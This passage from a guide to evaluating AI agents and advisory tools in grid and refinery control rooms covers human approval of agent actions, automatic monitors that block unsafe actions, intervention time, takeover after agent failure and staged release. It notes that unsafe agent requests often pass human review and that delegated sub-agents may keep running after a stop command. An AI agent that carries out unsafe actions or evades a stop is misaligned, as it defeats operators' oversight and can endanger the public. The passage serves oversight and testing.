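| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

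The last screen told volunteers what the action would do given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from the full invoice rows. Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. It is less certain that organising the facts around the consequence helped. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

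The volunteers were unpaid members of the public recruited on social media, so trained operators might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than an operator who sees one unsafe request a month.

The study also shows why approval time matters. At 60 requests an hour, reviewing the full logs would take about 39 minutes of each hour, and almost a third of the unsafe requests would still pass. Reviewing short descriptions instead would take 16 minutes, but more than half of the unsafe requests would pass. Medians understate the total if some decisions take very long, so an evaluator should add up the actual times.

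Automatic checks can stop actions that people miss. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracked where each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in one test. In a separate test, letting it block actions cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. The monitor and the operator need to be tested together. If a monitor refers 85% of unsafe requests to an operator and lets the rest through, and the operator rejects 70% of those referred, together they stop only about 60%.

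For the grid agent, the evaluator might plant a switching plan that is sound except that it relies on the facility's declared output, which is wrong. Another plan might consist of three steps that are each permitted but together leave a hospital with a single supply line. As when testing advice, crews should see these flawed plans rarely, among many good ones, and the evaluator also has to count the good plans that crews reject.

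Between such tests, the evaluator can look for signs that people have stopped checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The evaluator still needs the planted plans, because review times alone don't show whether reviewers are skilled or inattentive.

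### Measuring the time left to intervene

An operator can stop a bad action only if there is time to notice it, understand it and cancel it:

time left = time until the effect can no longer be prevented − time the operator needs to stop it

Suppose the agent announces a switching order three minutes before carrying it out. The typical operator takes 40 seconds to notice the announcement, 70 to find the fault and 20 to cancel the order, which leaves 50 seconds. But if one operator in ten needs 200 seconds, that operator cancels the order 20 seconds too late. The evaluator should therefore report the share of bad actions that crews stop in time, because the average response time can be under three minutes even when some operators respond too late.

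The measurement has to end at the point where an action becomes irreversible, which may come long before the agent finishes. In the invoice example, nobody can take the data back once the agent has sent the file. A redispatch request may be reversible for a few minutes, or later at a cost. Listing these points for every action also shows where the organisation could add a delay or require approval.

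When the operator is busy, it matters a lot whether the agent waits for approval or acts unless someone objects. A distracted operator delays good actions if the agent waits, and lets bad ones through if it acts by default. The evaluator can test both arrangements with the same plans while the operator handles a phone call or a second alarm. If crews stop 18 of 20 bad actions in quiet periods but only 8 of 20 during an alarm, the agent should not act by default during alarms.

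### Rehearsing takeover after the agent fails

Bainbridge's warning that people must take over when automation fails applies strongly to agents, because they can leave work half finished. Suppose the grid agent fails after ordering one of two switching actions and sending one of two redispatch requests. The operator has to find out what the agent has done, what is still in progress and what it has not started. If he assumes that both requests were sent, part of the overload will remain. If he sends both himself, one producer may cut its output twice.

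The evaluator can stop the agent at different points in a simulated run and measure:

- how long the operator takes to state correctly what the agent has and has not done
- how many actions the operator repeats or leaves out
- how long it takes to bring every line within its limit

Another crew should handle the same event by hand from the beginning. If that crew needs 12 minutes and the crew that takes over when the agent fails needs 20, the failure adds eight minutes. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the load is rising and how often the agent fails.

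Rehearsals should include different kinds of failure. A crash is easy to notice, but an agent may also stall without an error message or keep working from a measurement that stopped updating an hour ago. In those cases, the results should include how long the operator takes to realise that something is wrong. Some rehearsals should come after several quiet hours, and the organisation should repeat the rehearsals once operators have used the agent for months.

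The rehearsal should also include the stop command. An agent may have delegated work to other agents, which may keep working after it stops. The evaluator should check that every delegated task ends and that no queued action takes effect afterwards.

Operators also need the log most when the agent is down. If the log is stored on the same server as the agent, a single fault can make both unavailable, and the operator then has to work out what the agent did from the state of the grid. At least one rehearsal should therefore include taking that server offline.

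## Silent running, staged release and the decision to field

A tool that has done well in the simulator still has to work with live data and with crews who have other tasks. To limit the risk, an organisation can first run the tool without showing its output, then let a few operators use it, and release it more widely only if that trial goes well. Medicine has more published guidance on these steps than process control does, so several of the sources below come from hospitals.

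### Silent running

In silent running, the tool works on live data and the software records its output without showing it to operators. Medical researchers also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (a review of AI for choosing heart drugs) recommends locking the model during this phase. Evaluators should then check whether the necessary data arrive, how long results take, whether live cases differ from the training data and how often patients are of a kind the model does not support. In a refinery, the same checks might reveal a sensor that keeps sending its last reading during maintenance.

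Silent running also shows how many alerts operators would receive, and when. Suppose a tool produces 180 alerts in 60 shifts, an apparently manageable average of three per shift, but 45 of them come in the two shifts when the unit is restarting. Operators would receive more than 20 alerts per shift when they are busiest.

The silent run is also the best time to count false alerts. Once operators can see the alerts, an alert with no alarm after it may have been false, or the operator may have prevented the alarm. During the silent run, operators can't act on the alerts, but they will still correct some faults they notice themselves, so the evaluator has to check the log of their actions before counting an alert as false. The log also provides a baseline for how crews perform without the tool.

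Silent running provides no evidence about how operators will respond to the tool. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that ran in shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service. The results helped staff configure the software and prepare its safety case. Hiding the output removed the risk of automation bias, so the study could not measure that bias.

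Silent trials often leave out other useful checks. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians on site found, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the tool. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in healthcare.

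The organisation should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output warns of serious danger. An engineer could monitor the output and pass on such warnings, but the evaluator would then have to exclude those events from the record of what crews do unaided.

### The limited live trial

In the limited live trial, a few crews on one desk can see the output. They keep all their usual displays and alarms, and an engineer is on call. The evaluator can now observe how people use the tool in ordinary work, including uses nobody planned. Cresswell and colleagues warn that users may work around awkward software in ways that undermine its performance. For example, an operator who gets too many warnings might acknowledge them all once an hour without reading them. They also describe IBM's Watson software for cancer treatment, which increased doctors' workload and made recommendations that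 doctors considered unsafe. It was eventually abandoned because of problems with its usability and perceived usefulness.

The organisation should write the stopping rules before the trial begins. Some events should stop it immediately:

- An operator follows a wrong warning and takes the unit outside its safe limits.
- The tool delays or covers up an ordinary alarm.
- The tool fails without showing operators that it has failed.

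Other rules depend on counts. Suppose engineers reviewed the alerts from silent running and found no developing fault behind 60% of them. In the live trial, they review alerts in blocks of 20 and stop the trial if at least 17 in a block have no fault behind them. If the true rate is still 60%, each block has a 1.6% chance of triggering the rule, so over ten blocks the chance of stopping a tool that has not deteriorated is about 15%. If the rate has risen to 90%, the first block will trigger the rule 87% of the time. Because false alarms are possible, the rule should pause the trial for an investigation, and the trial can resume if nothing is wrong.

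The organisation also has to test the return to manual work. Operators with an advisory tool still have their old displays, but they may not realise they need them, because a crashed tool can look exactly like one with nothing to report. The evaluator can switch the tool off during a calm shift, telling only the shift supervisor, and measure how long the operators take to notice and resume their own checks. If they take 40 minutes, the display needs a clearer sign that the tool has stopped.

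Manual work also requires enough people. If managers give each operator more equipment to watch because the tool seems to help, the crew may no longer be able to work without it. Staffing and alarm settings should therefore stay the same until the trial ends.

Wider release can then proceed one desk or unit at a time. Each new unit needs its own short silent run, because its sensors and usual faults may differ. The organisation should keep the stopping rules and the off switch throughout.

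### What to record, following DECIDE-AI

A control room can take much of its list of what to record from DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first small-scale studies in which AI advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop its 27 items, 17 of which are specific to AI. The guideline covers whether the tool is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need.

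Adapted to a control room, the record should include:

- **Intended use:** the problem, current practice, the intended users, where the tool fits into the workflow and which outcome it should improve.
- **Version:** a unique reference for the state of the whole system at one time. Vasey and colleagues include the supporting software and hardware as well as the algorithm, so Copenhagen's undersized servers would have been part of the version.
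- **Users and setting:** how the organisation selected the operators, what training they had and where they used the tool. Vasey and colleagues note that clinical AI studies often report these details poorly.
- **Safety:** errors by the tool or its users, near misses and any harm that followed.
- **Human factors:** workload, usability and what operators did with each alert. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* advises recording how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations from the start, without waiting for proof that the model is accurate.
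- **Changes:** the date of every modification and any change in performance after it.

DECIDE-AI is an expert consensus on what to report and sets no pass mark, so a study can follow every item and still show that a tool is useless. The experts dropped two items on costs, which many of them considered a separate kind of evaluation. A refinery would have to add items on costs, because costs affect whether the tool is worth fielding. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the guideline leaves out trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. The experts disagreed about modifying a system during its evaluation, since changes can make the results hard to interpret.

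### Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, a tool for industrial control rooms, combines a plant's historical data with live measurements and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. In November 2025, Honeywell (2025) reported preliminary results from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The tool had forecast five potential events on a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, such a unit is a demanding place to test the tool because it has tight operating limits and conditions change fast.

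The commercial launch was on March 19, 2026, after a pilot phase that also included Chevron. In the launch announcement, Honeywell (2026) said warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have occurred.

These figures describe only one component, the software. They suggest that it can forecast some alarms early, which it must do to help at all, but an average warning time does not show how often the warning was early enough. Suppose the five warnings at Port Arthur had come 25, 20, 10, 3 and 2 minutes ahead. The average would be 12 minutes, but operators who needed eight minutes to correct the fault would have had enough time in only three cases. The average also leaves out any alarms that the tool missed. Even if the tool caught all five events that occurred, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

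Honeywell states that the warnings enabled operators to act quickly and helped to reduce downtime and flaring, the burning of excess gas. To support a claim like this about the workflow, the company would need to publish several other kinds of evidence:

- **False alerts.** The announcements do not report how many warnings were false.
- **Operator actions.** For each warning, the record should show whether the operator noticed it, what the operator did and when. An operator may already have been correcting the fault, in which case the warning added nothing.
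- **Upsets avoided.** An upset is a disturbance that forces the plant away from normal production. Many alarms do not lead to one. *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (Automation World, 2026) describes how a refinery used another company's software to reduce nuisance alarms. Predicting an alarm that the refinery could simply have removed would be of little value.
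- **Comparison with shifts without the tool.** Downtime might have fallen anyway because of better maintenance or easier raw materials. The evaluator can randomly choose weeks in which the warnings are visible and compare them with weeks in which the software only records them. Whole weeks are better than single shifts, because a fault that starts in one shift may cause an upset in the next.

The results of silent running can help an evaluator estimate how many alarms operators prevented. Suppose alarms followed 40 of every 100 warnings while the warnings were hidden, and 25 of every 100 once operators could see them. If the plant ran under similar conditions both times, operators prevented about 15 alarms per 100 warnings. The evaluator would still have to find out how many of those alarms would have led to upsets.

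Honeywell and its partners may have collected some of this evidence during the pilots. Until they publish it, a buyer can use the warning times to justify running a trial, but not to predict its result.

### Why 20 events can take ten months

If a unit has two relevant events a month, collecting 20 takes ten months on average. Because events arrive irregularly, the evaluator would have to plan for about 13 months to have a 90% chance of collecting 20.

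Twenty events still allow only a rough estimate. If the tool predicts 16 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The comparison between crews is even less certain. If crews avoid an upset in eight of ten events with the warnings and in five of ten without them, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The evaluator would need about 78 events, collected over more than three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

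The supplier may well update the model in that time. With an update every four months, a ten-month trial would cover three versions, with about eight events for each of the first two and four for the last. The combined result would mix all three versions, two of which would no longer be in use.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model until the trial ends. Operators then have to wait for improvements, and the supplier may still need to make urgent security fixes. If the model has to change, the evaluator can run the new version on recordings of the earlier events. If it gives nearly the same warnings at nearly the same times, and the display has not changed, there is a reasonable case for combining the results from both versions.

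Events accumulate faster across several units. Five similar units with two events a month each would provide 20 events in two months. But Operations Assistant builds on each site's own data and knowledge, so five sites may in effect be using five different tools. The evaluator should therefore report results for each site as well as the combined results.

It can also help to count something that happens more often than upsets. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure an outcome that is closer to the model's output and correlates with the outcome of interest. For the coking unit, this might be the number of times a temperature leaves its normal range. If that happens 20 times a month, the evaluator will have 200 cases in ten months. But the evaluator also has to check in past records that fewer temperature excursions go with fewer upsets. The simulator remains the best place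 to test responses to the rarest and most dangerous events.

### What to test again after a change

Evidence about a workflow applies to the version, people and procedures tested. If one of these changes, the evaluator can keep the results that the change does not affect and repeat the other tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version or alert threshold** | Component tests on the same recordings and a short silent run; simulator tests if the errors, timing or number of alerts have changed | Usability results, if the display is the same |
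| **Procedure** | The workflow map and hazard analysis, then the simulator scenarios that use the procedure | Component tests |
| **Staffing or experience** | Workload, response to wrong advice and return to manual work, with the new crew | Component tests |
| **Interface** | Simulator tests of whether operators notice, understand and reject alerts | Component tests, if the output and its timing are the same |
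| **Sensors or equipment** | Component tests on new data and a silent run; simulator tests if the faults or alerts differ | Usability results |
| **Authority to act** | The whole sequence, from hazard analysis to live trial | Forecast accuracy, if the model is the same |

Several of these changes can come at once. In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that includes Operations Assistant but can also make decisions on the operator's behalf. The company demonstrated it live at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell expects the platform to widen operators' responsibilities and to help less experienced operators run plants as veterans do. A plant that adopted it this way would give the tool more authority while giving less experienced operators more equipment to watch. An advisory pilot would not show whether those operators could stop a wrong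 action in time.

Not every small change needs a new trial. Richard and colleagues mention change control plans, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. A refinery might let its supplier retrain the model every month, provided the retrained model still detects at least as many of the recorded faults and produces no more than 10% more alerts. Any change outside those limits would go back to silent running.

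Performance can also change without a new version, for example as operators get used to the tool or lose practice. The organisation should therefore monitor the number of alerts per shift, the share that operators act on, the time they take to act and the events the tool misses. As with override rates, the evaluator has to review individual cases to find out why a figure has changed.

It is less clear how large a change should trigger new tests. Richard and colleagues call this an unresolved problem for agents, and the evidence from medicine is also limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies often call for clear ownership and a way to retire models, but it found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them in practice.

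### A short assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasons for deciding whether to put the tool into service, so that others can check them. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true for the tool to be acceptable, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims under real conditions. They also recommend assigning an owner and an expiry condition to the remaining uncertainty.

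The example below is for an imaginary tool that warns operators of developing faults on a coking unit. All the details are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | With version 3.2 and two operators at the console, crews begin to correct developing faults at least three minutes sooner on average than without the tool, and they reject most wrong warnings. |
| **Evidence** | On two years of recordings, the tool warned of 36 of 48 faults at least eight minutes ahead. In 60 days of silent running, it produced three alerts per shift on average. In the simulator, ten crews responded five minutes sooner on average with the tool (95% interval 3 to 7) and rejected 17 of 20 wrong warnings. In a six-month live trial with 12 faults, crews responded about four minutes sooner when the warnings were visible. |
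| **Argument** | The simulator used the unit's own displays and normal staffing, and its wrong warnings came from silent running. The live trial gave a similar gain in time, so the simulator result probably applies to ordinary work. |
| **Remaining doubt** | The trial was too small to show whether upsets became rarer. It included no restart, so the tool stays off during restarts. Nobody has used it for more than six months. |
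| **Expiry date** | September 30, 2027, or earlier if the model, display, staffing, procedures or sensors change. |
| **Owner** | Dana Ruiz, operations manager for the unit, who can switch the tool off without further approval. |

The refinery would like to know whether the tool prevents upsets, but the 12 faults provide evidence only that crews respond sooner, so the claim is limited to that. Someone outside the evaluation team normally decides whether to field the tool, and may still consider this evidence enough because the decision also depends on cost and operational need. Besides full release or rejection, the refinery could approve the tool for one unit or extend the trial.

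### Where the case breaks

The argument is often the weak point in an assurance case for an advisory tool, as it is for agents. Honeywell's announcements, read as an assurance case, contain a claim (less downtime and flaring) and some evidence (five early forecasts). They lack an argument that operators acted because of the forecasts and that downtime would otherwise have been longer, and more forecasts of the same kind would not supply one.

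The invented case could fail at the same point if a manager told the board that the tool prevents upsets, because the existing evidence would not support that claim. To guard against this, a reviewer who did not write the case can ask what else could explain each result. For the live trial, one answer might be that the most experienced crew happened to work most of the weeks with visible warnings.

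A sound case can also become outdated when the operation changes. If one of the two console operators leaves and the refinery does not replace them, the tests no longer reflect the current crew, even though the software is still version 3.2. The people who approve staffing changes therefore need to know that the case depends on staffing. The case's owner may also change jobs, so the case should pass to a named successor before then.

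An expiry date has little effect if the tool stays on after that date. The organisation can make silent running the default. If nobody has reviewed the evidence and renewed the case by September 30, the software keeps recording but hides its warnings from operators until someone does.
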